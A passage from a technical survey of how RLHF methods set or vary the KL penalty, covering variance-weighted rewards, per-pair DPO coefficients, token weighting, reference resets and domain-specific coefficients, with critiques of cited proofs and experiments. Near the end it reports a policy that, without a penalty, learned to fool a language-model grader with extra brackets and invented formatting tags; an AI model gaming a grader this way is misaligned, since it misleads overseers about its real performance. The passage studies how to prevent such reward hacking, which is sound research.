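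$$\frac{\hat R(x,y)-c_x}{\sigma^2(x,y)},\qquad c_x=\frac{\sum_y \hat R(x,y)/\sigma^2(x,y)}{\sum_y 1/\sigma^2(x,y)}.$$

The baseline $c_x$ is an average score that gives more weight to reliable scores.

The proof uses the fact that the sign of the true gain depends on a weighted sum of the scores, whatever matrix defines the trust region. This sum is normally distributed, so if its mean is $m$ and its standard deviation is $s$, the risk is $\Phi(-m/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $m/s$ is largest, and the risk is therefore smallest, when each score's weight is proportional to $(r^*-c^*_x)/\sigma^2$, where $c^*_x$ is the same average taken over the true rewards. Weighting by $\Sigma$ produces these weights even though the developer doesn't know $r^*$.

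The same calculation works across prompts. Take prompts A and B again, equally common and each with two equally likely answers whose true rewards differ by 1. Suppose the error in the estimated difference has a variance of 0.25 at A and 4 at B. With an unweighted trust region, the policy moves on each prompt in proportion to the estimated difference. The total gain then has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2.06 in suitable units, so the probability of a negative total gain is $\Phi(-0.97)$, or 17%. Dividing the movement on each prompt by that prompt's error variance raises the mean to 4.25 with the same standard deviation, which reduces the probability to 2%.

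A tighter uniform penalty can't achieve this reduction. When updates are small, changing the coefficient rescales the gain without changing its sign, so losses become smaller but no less frequent. In the earlier net-value calculation, by contrast, raising the uniform coefficient achieved most of the benefit.

### What the theorem implies for the coefficient

Near the reference policy, the KL divergence is itself approximately a quadratic measure:

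$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\approx\frac12\sum_y\frac{\big(\pi(y\mid x)-\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

An ordinary KL penalty minimises risk on a single prompt if the variance of each response's reward score is proportional to $1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. This would happen if labelers rated responses sampled from the reference policy and the reward model learned each response's score separately, because the score of a response sampled half as often would have twice the variance.

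When this calculation is extended to several prompts, the coefficient $\beta(x)$ that minimises risk is proportional to $\mathcal D(x)/N_x$, where $\mathcal D(x)$ is prompt $x$'s share of the training prompts and $N_x$ is its number of labels. Frequent prompts need a larger coefficient because errors on them affect the average more. If labels follow the same distribution as the training prompts, the ratio is constant and a uniform coefficient is already best, so on this account a varying penalty is justified only when the two distributions differ. In the earlier example, legal questions were 100 times more common in training than in the labelled data, so their coefficient should be about 100 times that of other prompts.

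However, the coefficient that minimises risk can differ from the one that maximises value. The risk-minimising coefficient is 16 times as large at B as at A. In the Gaussian model, which treated divergence as harmful in itself, the best coefficients were 5 at B and 1.25 at A, a ratio of only four. This difference grows as data accumulate, because a coefficient proportional to the variance falls towards zero, while the Gaussian model's coefficient never falls below $\beta_0$. A developer who used the variance alone would remove the protection for abilities and variety on the best-covered prompts.

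The risk measure also treats a loss of 0.001 the same as a loss of 10. Because it compares averages over all prompts, a policy that reliably gains on egg questions and reliably does harm on the grazing licence can have almost no risk by this measure. The theorem also assumes that errors have mean zero, so it gives no protection against a shared bias such as sycophancy.

### RAPO

Most training code limits KL divergence, and a language model can't easily use the quadratic constraint. Banerjee and Gopalan therefore put the variance into the reward. Their algorithm, RAPO, keeps the KL constraint and replaces each score by

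$$\tilde R(x,y)=\frac{\hat R(x,y)-c_x}{\sigma^2(x,y)}.$$

If all responses to a prompt have the same variance, $c_x$ cancels and the optimal policy is the one for the original scores with coefficient $\beta\sigma^2(x)$. RAPO then has the same optimum as coverage-weighted anchoring, with reward variance as the measure of evidence.

When the variances differ between responses, RAPO moves high-variance scores towards the middle. Suppose three answers about the licence are equally likely under the reference policy, with scores of 3, 1 and 0 and variances of 8, 1 and 1. With $\beta=1$, the original scores give the policy (84%, 11%, 4%). RAPO's baseline is 0.65 and its adjusted rewards are 0.29, 0.35 and −0.65, which give (41%, 43%, 16%). The first answer's probability still rises from 33% under the reference policy to 41%, whereas subtracting half the variance from each score, a rule from the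 previous section, would reduce it to 14%. RAPO is therefore closer to Soft-SPIBB, which limits changes in either direction.

With the KL constraint, the theorem's guarantee holds only if the reference policy is uniform. For small updates, the constraint scales the change in each response's probability by its reference probability, so RAPO's changes are roughly proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\hat R-c_x)/\sigma^2$. If the variances already reflect how often the reference policy generated each response for labeling, RAPO corrects for coverage twice and concentrates too much of the change on common responses.

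Banerjee and Gopalan measured this loss in a simulation with a very uneven reference policy. The risk was 0.414 with plain KL, 0.374 with the variance-weighted KL method, and 0.194 with a quadratic constraint that ignored the variances. In that simulation, the choice of distance mattered far more than the weighting.

A likely reason is that a KL constraint makes the result depend on a few common responses, so the reward errors on those responses have little chance to cancel. If the reference policy divides its probability equally among $n$ responses, with true-reward variance $V$ and error variance $\sigma^2$, the risk for small updates is about $\Phi(-\sqrt{nV/\sigma^2})$. With $V/\sigma^2=0.1$, the risk is 16% for ten responses and 33% for two. The unweighted quadratic constraint instead spreads the update evenly over all responses, common or rare.

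Despite that advantage, the quadratic constraint isn't usable for language models, because it moves probabilities by amounts that don't depend on how likely the responses were. A response with a reference probability of $10^{-22}$ would reach zero after a tiny decrease, and almost every long response is that improbable. According to an appendix to the revised paper, training on whole sequences can't reach the small-update regime. The theorem fails outside that regime, and the weighting eventually stops mattering. If the trust region is large enough to contain every policy, the best choice is to put all the probability on the highest-scoring response, regardless of the variances.

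Calculating $c_x$ exactly would require scoring every possible response, so the language-model version approximates it with one baseline for the whole batch. On prompts with low scores, this can make the policy favour answers whose rewards are less certain. Suppose two answers to a prompt have equal scores but variances of 1 and 4. If both score 2 above the batch baseline, their adjusted rewards are 2 and 0.5, and the policy favours the lower-variance answer by 4.5 to 1 at $\beta=1$. If both score 2 below, the adjusted rewards are −2 and −0.5, and the policy favours the higher-variance answer by the same factor. Prompts on unfamiliar subjects might well have both low scores and uneven variances. Computing a separate baseline for each prompt by averaging over its sampled responses, as GRPO does, would avoid most of this problem.

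### How RAPO performed

In simulated bandits with a fixed set of responses, Banerjee and Gopalan report a risk of 5% to 7% with variance weighting and 16% to 19% without it. These simulations satisfy the theory's assumptions, including that the variances are known.

The language-model results are less uniform. At the widest radius tested, the risk was 0.047 with RAPO and 0.643 with ordinary training for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.247 and 0.378 for Pythia-1.4B. At one tight radius, RAPO brought no gain. A theorem about small updates would suggest the clearest benefit at tight radii, so something else must at least partly explain the large improvement for Qwen.

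RAPO may have reduced the risk by moving the policy less. Ordinary training left Qwen below the reference policy in nearly two thirds of cases, so a shorter run or a higher uniform coefficient might also have reduced the risk. Dividing scores by large variances shrinks the rewards, which can have the same effect as raising the coefficient everywhere. Ruling this out would require the KL divergence that each method reached, which the appendix does not give. The appendix also omits the mean gold reward, which is needed to judge whether the safer policy was useful, because a risk of 0.047 is compatible with either a substantial improvement in quality or a tiny, reliable one.

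The reward models were also unusually poor. Their heads identified the preferred response only 58.6% of the time, 11 percentage points below the InstructGPT reward models. Caution should help most when the reward model is poor, so the gains may be smaller with a good one. The paper gives inconsistent sample sizes for the Qwen results, either 20 or 60 to 69. Even with only 20 independent runs per method, a difference as large as the one between 0.047 and 0.643 would be very unlikely to arise by chance, but the smaller differences would be hard to interpret.

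### Weighting the KL penalty itself

A companion paper from July 2025 put the variance into the penalty and left the reward unchanged. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained policies with PPO to maximise

$$\mathbb E_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\hat R(x,y)-\beta\,\sigma^2(x,y)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

This is the response-level coefficient $\beta(x,y)$ considered at the start, so the penalty can again become negative. In the earlier example, with coefficients of 1 and 3, it falls as low as −0.22, which rewards the policy for leaving the reference.

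Banerjee and colleagues state that the optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{\hat R/(\beta\sigma^2)}$. Their proof divides by $\sigma^2$ inside the average over responses, which is valid only if the variance is the same for every response to a prompt. The correct optimum is

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{\hat R(x,y)-\lambda_x}{\beta\sigma^2(x,y)}-1\right),$$

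where $\lambda_x$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The difference matters because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. Adding a constant to every score changes the stated formula's preferences between responses with different variances, but in the correct formula $\lambda_x$ rises by the same amount and nothing changes. RAPO's $c_x$ does a similar job.

The companion paper's risk theorem has a related gap. Its proof doesn't require the changes in probability to sum to zero, so its formula gives almost no risk whenever all the true rewards are far from zero, even if they are equal and there is nothing to gain. The theorem also compares the two methods at different radii, chosen so that the unweighted constraint allows every policy the weighted one does. The researchers call this a fair comparison. For small updates, the radius affects how widely the results vary but not the risk. A method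 confined to a smaller region will tend to have steadier results whether or not its weighting is good.

The experiments are more informative about average quality than those for RAPO. For each of seven combinations of model and reward source, Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 policies with ordinary PPO and 80 with the weighted penalty. For GPT-2, the reward was the mean score of the ten-head ensemble discussed earlier, and a separate model based on Llama 3 8B supplied the gold reward. For the other two models, they prompted a commercial or open language model to imagine a diverse population and give a range, on a scale of 1 to 100, for how people would rate the text's style. They drew each reward at random from that range and treated the midpoint as the true reward.

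| Policy and source of rewards | Mean true reward: plain, weighted | Risk: plain, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ensemble | 0.31, 0.34 | 0.29, 0.05 |
| Mistral-7B, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 29.21, 29.25 | 0.48, 0.41 |
| Mistral-7B, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.09, 33.06 | 0.36, 0.07 |
| Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-V3 | 45.97, 45.98 | 0.18, 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 28.37, 28.36 | 0.29, 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32.12, 32.13 | 0.39, 0.16 |
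| Qwen2.5-0.5B, DeepSeek-V3 | 46.01, 46.00 | 0.29, 0.24 |

The weighted penalty lowered the measured risk in every row without significantly changing mean reward. It also made training more consistent, reducing the variance of the results across the 80 policies by a factor of 2.5 to 9 in every row.

Three of the reductions in risk are too small to count as evidence. The paper reports p-values of 0.028, 0.038 and 0.042 for the two Gemini 1.5 Flash rows and the Qwen row with DeepSeek-V3. But with 80 policies per method, a standard one-sided test on the rounded risks gives p-values of about 0.19 for Mistral with Gemini 1.5 Flash and 0.24 for each of the other two. The other four reductions are significant.

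Training also improved the policies very little. If the 80 averages are roughly normal, the reported risks and variances imply gains over the reference policy of only 0.02 to 0.22 points in the six rows with a 100-point scale. The listed learning rate for Qwen is $3.14\times10^{-9}$, more than 10,000 times lower than Mistral's. If that figure is right, the Qwen policies can hardly have changed. These six rows therefore provide almost no evidence about overoptimization, which occurs when a policy moves far from the reference policy.

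The GPT-2 row is the best evidence for the method. The researchers chose coefficients of 0.2 for the plain penalty and 0.05 for the weighted one to keep both policies at a similar KL divergence from the reference policy. This choice is plausible because the ensemble's median variance on chat prompts was 3.81, so the typical weighted coefficient was about 0.19, close to the plain 0.2. If the divergences did match, the weighted penalty reduced risk from 0.29 to 0.05 by changing where the policy moved rather than how far it moved.

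Even so, the experiment doesn't measure the risk in the theorem. The theorem concerns the chance that a newly trained reward model will mislead the policy, but all 80 GPT-2 policies were trained on the same ensemble mean, with the same errors. Their results differ because of randomness in PPO and in the sampled responses. Testing the theorem would require training a new reward model for each policy. In the other six rows the noise does vary, but the program draws new noise each time it scores a response, so much of it averages out during training. A trained reward model repeats its errors, which the policy can then exploit.

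Like UARM's intervals, the rating ranges measure disagreement among people. Since the program generated the noise from the same range that it used to calculate $\sigma^2$, the penalty had the correct variance for every response. The six rows therefore show what a developer could achieve with perfect variance estimates. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that badly calibrated estimates could make the penalty too strong or too weak and reduce performance. The GPT-2 run used estimated variances, but these were for absolute scores, not the differences between responses.

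### When the uncertainty is uneven

If variance weighting works by moving the policy towards better-supported changes, its benefit should depend on how unevenly uncertainty is spread. Banerjee and colleagues tested this first in simulation. When they drew reward variances from between 3 and 100, the results of ordinary optimisation had about 16 times the variance of the weighted method's. The ratio fell to 1.5 when they narrowed the range to between 3 and 10.

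They then trained the small Qwen model with narrower rating scales, which made the standard deviations of the rewards more alike.

| Rating scale | Variance of the rewards' standard deviations | Variance of results, plain divided by weighted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 17 | 4.5 |
| 1 to 50 | 5.6 | 3.7 |
| 1 to 20 | 0.92 | 2.6 |
| 1 to 10 | 0.11 | 1.8 |

The trend agrees with the theory and with the results of Singh and colleagues on uneven robot data. But a narrower scale also makes all the variances smaller. Dividing the scale by ten divides the rewards by about ten and the variances by about 100, so the weighted penalty becomes roughly ten times weaker relative to the reward. This weaker penalty may explain some of the decline in the benefit. An experiment could separate the two explanations by holding the average variance fixed and changing only how much the variance differs between prompts.

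## Penalties that vary by other signals

The variance-weighted penalties keep a policy closer to the reference policy where the reward is uncertain. Other methods vary the penalty with how easily the policy separates a preference pair, how high a response scores, which token comes next or how long training has run. None of these signals measures how much preference data supports the reward, and some of the rules contradict each other.

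### By preference pair

DPO's loss contains the coefficient $\beta$, so each preference pair can have its own $\beta$. Let $h$ be the log-ratio of policy to reference on the preferred response minus the log-ratio on the rejected one. It measures how far the policy has moved towards the preferred response. The loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$, where $\beta h$ is the pair's margin, the reward gap that the policy implies.

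Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, raise $\beta$ when the margin is large, on the grounds that easy pairs teach little and invite overfitting. They used about 170,000 dialogues with human preferences, and made an easier dataset by replacing the rejected responses with those of a small supervised model. For a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on the original pairs, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the win rate from 42% to 33%. On the easier pairs, a higher $\beta$ helped. Their rule for pair $i$ is

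$$\beta_i=\beta_0\big[1+\alpha(M_i-M_0)\big],$$

where $M_i$ is the pair's margin, $M_0$ is a running average of margins and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment.

On a mixture with 40% easy pairs, applying this rule to each pair separately won 16.8% of comparisons, compared with 29.2% for ordinary DPO. A version that gives the whole batch one coefficient, based on its average margin, won 34.9%. Wu and colleagues adopted the batch version and added a filter that tends to drop pairs with extreme margins. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the changing coefficient alone raised the win rate from 51.5% to 55.2%, and adding the filter raised it to 57.1%.

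ε-DPO, the method of *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, does set a coefficient for each pair. It estimates how the policy would look under a slightly higher or lower $\beta$ by combining the next-token scores of the current policy and the reference policy, which DPO computes anyway. If the preferred response's odds over the rejected one rise steadily as $\beta$ falls, the pair gets $\beta/(1+\varepsilon)$. If they rise steadily as $\beta$ grows, it gets $\beta/(1-\varepsilon)$. Otherwise $\beta$ stays the same. The average over the batch becomes the starting $\beta$ for the next step.

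For small $\varepsilon$, differentiating the method's formula simplifies the test. Let $K_+$ and $K_-$ be the KL divergences between the policy's and the reference's next-token distributions, summed along the preferred and the rejected response. ε-DPO lowers $\beta$ when $h>K_+-K_-$ and raises it when $h<K_+-K_-$. The adjustment therefore depends on whether the policy has already learned to favour the preferred response, after a correction for general drift. On average, the pairs for which ε-DPO raises $\beta$ have smaller margins than those for which it lowers $\beta$, which is the opposite of β-DPO's rule.

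Raising $\beta$ in DPO can also either strengthen or weaken an update. The size of the update to $h$ is $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$, which grows with $\beta$ while the policy gives the preferred response less than about a 78% chance of winning, and shrinks above that. β-DPO's per-pair rule therefore tends to weaken updates on both the hardest and the easiest pairs, while ε-DPO tends to strengthen both.

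Suppose thousands of consistent comparisons concern boiling eggs and one concerns the grazing licence. The egg pairs soon have large margins, so β-DPO's per-pair rule would give them a high coefficient and the licence pair a low one. Coverage-weighted anchoring would do the reverse. ε-DPO would also give the licence pair the higher coefficient, but in DPO a higher coefficient makes the first updates from that single comparison stronger. If the label is wrong and the policy has already learned the right answer from related pairs, $h$ is negative. ε-DPO would then usually push the policy harder towards the mistake, while β-DPO's per-pair rule would push it less hard.

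With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, ε-DPO won 46.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 after an adjustment for response length, against 43.4% for β-DPO and 40.3% for DPO. SimPO, which has no reference policy, won 44.7%, so a gain of roughly this size doesn't require better anchoring. It is also unclear how much of ε-DPO's gain comes from treating pairs differently. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the coefficients in a batch differ by at most 2%, but the shared starting value can fall to 37% of its original level in 100 steps if every pair lowers it. A run that applied this changing shared value to every pair would separate the effect of the drift from the effect of treating pairs differently.

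### By advantage

Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models*, vary the coefficient with the advantage $A$, a response's reward relative to the average for its prompt. Their method, ADRPO, uses a coefficient of

$$\beta_0-A,$$

which loosens the hold on high-scoring responses and tightens it on low-scoring ones. For language models they set $\beta_0=0.04$ and limit $A$ to between −0.04 and 0.04, so the coefficient lies between 0 and 0.08.

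GRPO divides advantages by their standard deviation, and about 97% of values from a standard normal distribution lie outside ±0.04. In practice, then, the penalty is zero for nearly every response that scores above average and twice the usual size for nearly all others. With right-or-wrong rewards, the average coefficient on a prompt is about $2\beta_0(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of correct responses. It is 0.07 if one response in eight is correct and 0.01 if seven in eight are. The strength of the penalty therefore depends on how difficult the prompt is, whether or not the reward is reliable.

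A variance-weighted penalty would restrain a response whose high score is doubtful, but ADRPO weakens the penalty because the score is high. Suppose one overrated response scores above average, all others score below, and each response has its own parameter. With GRPO's usual estimate of the KL term, ADRPO pushes the overrated response back towards its reference probability with $2\pi$ times the force of a uniform penalty, where $\pi$ is the response's current probability. The force is one fiftieth of the uniform penalty's when $\pi$ is 1%, and exceeds it when $\pi$ is above 50%, because the doubled penalty on the other responses opposes the fall in their probabilities. ADRPO therefore gives the least protection against a reward error while the overrated response is still rare in the policy's output, when the error would be easiest to contain.

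The language-model results can't show whether this happens. Fan and colleagues trained Qwen models with about half a billion parameters against a learned reward model, and report that one reached a final reward five times that of GRPO. They scored the results with the same reward model, so overoptimization would also raise this score. The ratio also has no clear meaning, because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary.

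A test on questions about audio clips is more informative because it measures correct answers. A seven-billion-parameter model scored 68.6% before training, 74.2% with GRPO and 76.0% with ADRPO. But a program also checked the answers during training, so the test covers only the case in which a high reward is reliable. The size of the adjustment made little difference. Halving the limit on $A$ gave 76.1% and doubling it gave 75.7%, even though the coefficient could then fall to −0.04, which rewards the policy for moving away from the reference.

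The image results are the best evidence that a rule of this kind can work with an imperfect reward. Fan and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter image generator to match prompts according to CLIP, a model that compares text with images. ADRPO raised the average score from ImageReward, a separate model of human preferences, from 0.97 to 1.61, compared with 1.22 for an earlier method with a fixed penalty. Variety stayed at its original level under ADRPO but fell by about a quarter under the fixed penalty. But the two methods also use different reward terms, so the changing coefficient may not explain the whole difference.

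### By token

Some tokens decide an answer and others merely continue it, and researchers disagree about which to hold more tightly. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, reduce the penalty where the pretrained model is unsure what comes next. They multiply each token's log-ratio by

$$J(s)^k,\qquad J(s)=1-\frac{H(s)}{H_{\max}},$$

where $s$ is the text so far, $H(s)$ is the entropy of the pretrained model's next-token distribution and $H_{\max}$ is the largest possible entropy. This weight depends only on the text so far, so the reference policy still has the lowest penalty.

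They trained an 85-million-parameter GPT-2 model to add numbers of up to seven digits, showing its working, then used reinforcement learning on eight-digit numbers with a reward of 1 for a correct sum. Most failures began at a few critical tokens, where the model had to copy an eighth digit but its training favored ending the number. Its certainty $J$ was 0.13 lower at these tokens than elsewhere. If certainty elsewhere is close to 1, the exponent they used, $k=150$, reduces the penalty at a critical token by a factor of about a billion. A token with a certainty of 0.999 keeps 86% of its penalty.

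The model with the weighted penalty learned the longer sums significantly better. Under the ordinary penalty, the probability of a correct choice at critical tokens often fell back to its starting value. Exponents from 10 to 500 gave slight gains with wide error margins, 1,000 showed early signs of instability, and 10,000 sharply reduced performance. Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that their weight does not address overconfidence. If a pretrained model assigned high probability to the wrong digit, the full penalty would still apply to correcting it.

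The reward in this task was always right, but the same rule could be dangerous with a learned reward. Suppose an answer about the grazing licence begins with "Yes" or "No" and the pretrained model is undecided between them. The penalty on that word would almost vanish, so even a small reward error could determine which one the model chooses. An ordinary KL penalty already makes an undecided choice easier to change than a confident one, and the weighting greatly strengthens this effect.

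Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, take the opposite position. They argue that the most important tokens dominate the implied reward and are therefore the most open to overoptimization, so the policy should have less freedom to change them. Their training loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta|y_+|\sum_t a_+^t\ell_+^t-\beta|y_-|\sum_t a_-^t\ell_-^t\right),$$

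where $\ell^t$ is a token's log-ratio between the policy and the reference, $|y|$ is the response's length and the weights $a^t$ sum to 1 within each response. To find the weights, they ask the reference model which of the two responses is better and record how much attention its one-word verdict pays to each token. They do this twice, with the responses in both orders, and average the results.

Words such as "Yes", "No", "True" and "doesn't" receive some of the highest weights. The first word of the licence answer might therefore get a heavy penalty under this method and almost none under Vassoyan and colleagues' rule. In a typical response from one of the two models tested, the heaviest token had roughly 30 times the average weight.

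However, training changes the heavily weighted tokens most, because each token's share of the update is proportional to its weight. The argument that higher weights keep tokens closer to the reference policy assumes a fixed reward, but DPO infers the reward from the same weighted log-ratios. The method is better understood as concentrating learning on the words that decide a judgment, where a wrong label would also have its largest effect.

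The results depend on the starting model. For an instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the method's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 60.8%, against 49.0% for DPO, but on Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, it was 52.1% against 54.0%. For a model with only supervised training, the method scored slightly lower than DPO on AlpacaEval (21.6% to 22.9%) and much higher on Arena-Hard (49.7% to 38.5%). The weights come from the reference model, so they don't reflect how many labelers considered similar answers.

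### By training time

A developer can also loosen the hold as training proceeds by replacing the reference policy with the current one at intervals. With exact optimisation, the policy after $i$ rounds of training is

$$\pi_i(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{i\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

the same as after a single round with coefficient $\beta/i$. In theory, therefore, these reference resets only lower the coefficient step by step, equally for every prompt.

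In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues found a larger effect in practice. They compared resets against a tuned penalty towards a fixed reference, using a gold reward model to judge summaries and GPT-4.1-Nano to judge answers to general instructions. The table gives win rates in percent.

| Task and model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
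|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Summaries, Qwen 0.5B | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 82.5 | 82.0 |
| Instructions, Qwen 0.5B | 16.9 | 17.4 |
| Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | 27.6 | 27.1 |
| Instructions, Qwen 3B | 52.8 | 49.2 |

For the smallest Pythia model, no value of $\beta$ with a fixed reference performed as well as resetting the reference, so resetting is not equivalent to lowering $\beta$ in real training. The advantage disappeared on general instructions, perhaps partly because the researchers stopped those runs before overoptimization had its full effect.

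Ackermann and colleagues explain this by saying that many reward errors are sharp peaks, where a small change in the response changes the score a lot. If each round continues after the reward has levelled off, the policy settles in a flatter region, where the reward model predicts the gold model's preferences more accurately. They then encouraged flatness directly by subtracting a multiple of the squared size of the policy gradient from the objective. Without a KL penalty, this gave win rates of 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2% on instructions, the highest for each of the three models. They note that the method could favour a reward error that is broad and flat. Sycophancy may be such an error, since many answers that agree with the user can score too high.

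Resets also don't permanently limit how far the model can move from the original. In the earlier sycophancy example, one round at $\beta=1$ raises the share of agreeing responses from 50% to 62%, and ten rounds raise it to 99%.

In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use response coverage to explain why resets help. Coverage here means the probability of producing the best responses. They prove that REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind PPO and GRPO, can make the best response extremely rare even while the average reward rises, which they call coverage collapse.

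Suppose, for example, that the best answer earns 1, a decent one 0.9 and a bad one 0, with probabilities of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If each answer has its own parameter, a gradient step changes that parameter in proportion to the answer's probability times its reward minus the average reward of 0.77. This is 0.039 for the best answer and 0.089 for the decent one. The decent answer's parameter increases more because the policy produces that answer more often, so the best answer's probability falls at first. The formula for the optimal policy, by contrast, always raises the best answer's probability.

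In the worst case that Huang and colleagues construct, the original model gives the best response at least one time in six. But the number of steps needed to come within $\Delta$ of the best reward still grows exponentially with $1/\sqrt\Delta$, even with exact gradients and a KL penalty towards the original model. The penalty has to be weak for the policy to improve enough, and a weak penalty pulls the policy back strongly only after the probability of the best response has fallen close to zero.

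Resets allow a strong penalty in every round because the small improvements add up. Let $C$ be the average over prompts of one divided by the original model's probability of giving a best response. If the policy comes close enough to the optimum in each round, its shortfall in reward after $T$ rounds is at most $\beta\log(2C)/T$. With $\beta=1$ and $C=6$, about 250 rounds reduce the shortfall to at most 0.01. For most prompts, the policy also remains at least half as likely as the original model to give a best response.

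The theorem requires each round to end within a KL divergence of about $6\times10^{-9}$ of its optimum, which is very strict, and its guarantee about best responses then covers only about 80% of prompts. It therefore explains why resets can help but doesn't show that a practical run meets its conditions. It also defines the best response as the one with the highest given reward, so if the reward model overrates a wrong answer about the grazing licence, resets preserve the policy's ability to find that answer.

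Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, replace the fixed anchor with a correction of the policy's latest response. They show the reference model the prompt and the response $y$ and ask for a version $y'$ with as few changes as possible. If $r(x,y')>r(x,y)$, training adds the penalty

$$-\eta\sum_t\log\pi(y'_t\mid x,y'_{<t}),$$

which teaches the policy to produce the corrected text, with a weight of $\eta$. The sum stops at the end of the shorter version. If the reference model finds nothing to correct, it repeats the response, the rewards are equal and there is no penalty.

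On general dialogue and programming problems, a three-billion-parameter Llama model's reward kept rising under this constraint, whereas it levelled off with an ordinary KL penalty and eventually collapsed with no constraint. In another programming test, adding the refiner to DAPO raised the average share of problems solved on the first attempt by a relative 30.8%. DAPO has no KL term, so this result compares the refiner with no anchoring rather than with a well-tuned KL penalty.

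The weak point is the condition on the reward. If the policy wrongly writes that the licence survives the sale and the refiner corrects it, training discards the correction whenever the reward model scores the wrong answer higher. The constraint then disappears because of the error it should limit. Scoring code by running it makes such mistakes less likely. For dialogue, Ma and colleagues report the score of the reward model used in training, which can't reveal that model's own mistakes. They also expect more corrections to fail the condition as the policy improves, so the constraint should loosen over time even if the reward model gets no better.

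### By domain

The simplest varying penalty has one coefficient for each kind of task. DeepSeek-V3.2's developers, for example, use a weak penalty or none for mathematics. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team kept it to stabilise training. Huang and colleagues list DeepSeek among the developers that reset the reference policy, and show that the methods used for the Kimi models have the same effect without an explicit reset. Developers who keep a penalty may therefore be anchoring to a recent policy, which protects much less of the original model's behaviour.

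Mathematics differs from conversation in many ways besides the reliability of its rewards, so these choices alone don't show that reliability is the reason for weaker anchoring. An experiment by Ackermann and colleagues tests this more directly, because it changes the reward but keeps the questions the same. They trained two Qwen models on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. In one set of runs, a program checked the answers, and in the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model was given the correct answer and graded each response from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

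| Reward and model | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program, 0.5B | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Program, 1.5B | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Language model, 0.5B | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Language model, 1.5B | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The KL penalty did harm or made little difference when a program checked the answers, but it helped when a language model graded them. Without the penalty, the larger model learned to confuse the grader with extra brackets and invented formatting tags, and its performance collapsed almost completely. The larger model's figures come from single runs, but the difference between 1.9% and 55.5% is too large to dismiss. These results are good evidence for choosing the KL coefficient according to how far the reward can be trusted. The gradient penalty did better than the KL penalty in every row, so a stronger KL penalty wasn't the best response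 to the unreliable grader.

A developer who sets coefficients by domain doesn't need to estimate uncertainty for individual prompts. They can train with a few values in each domain and check the results against reliable answers or fresh human judgments. The drawback is that every prompt in a domain gets the same coefficient, including prompts as different as the egg question and the grazing licence, which would both fall under a category such as "general advice".
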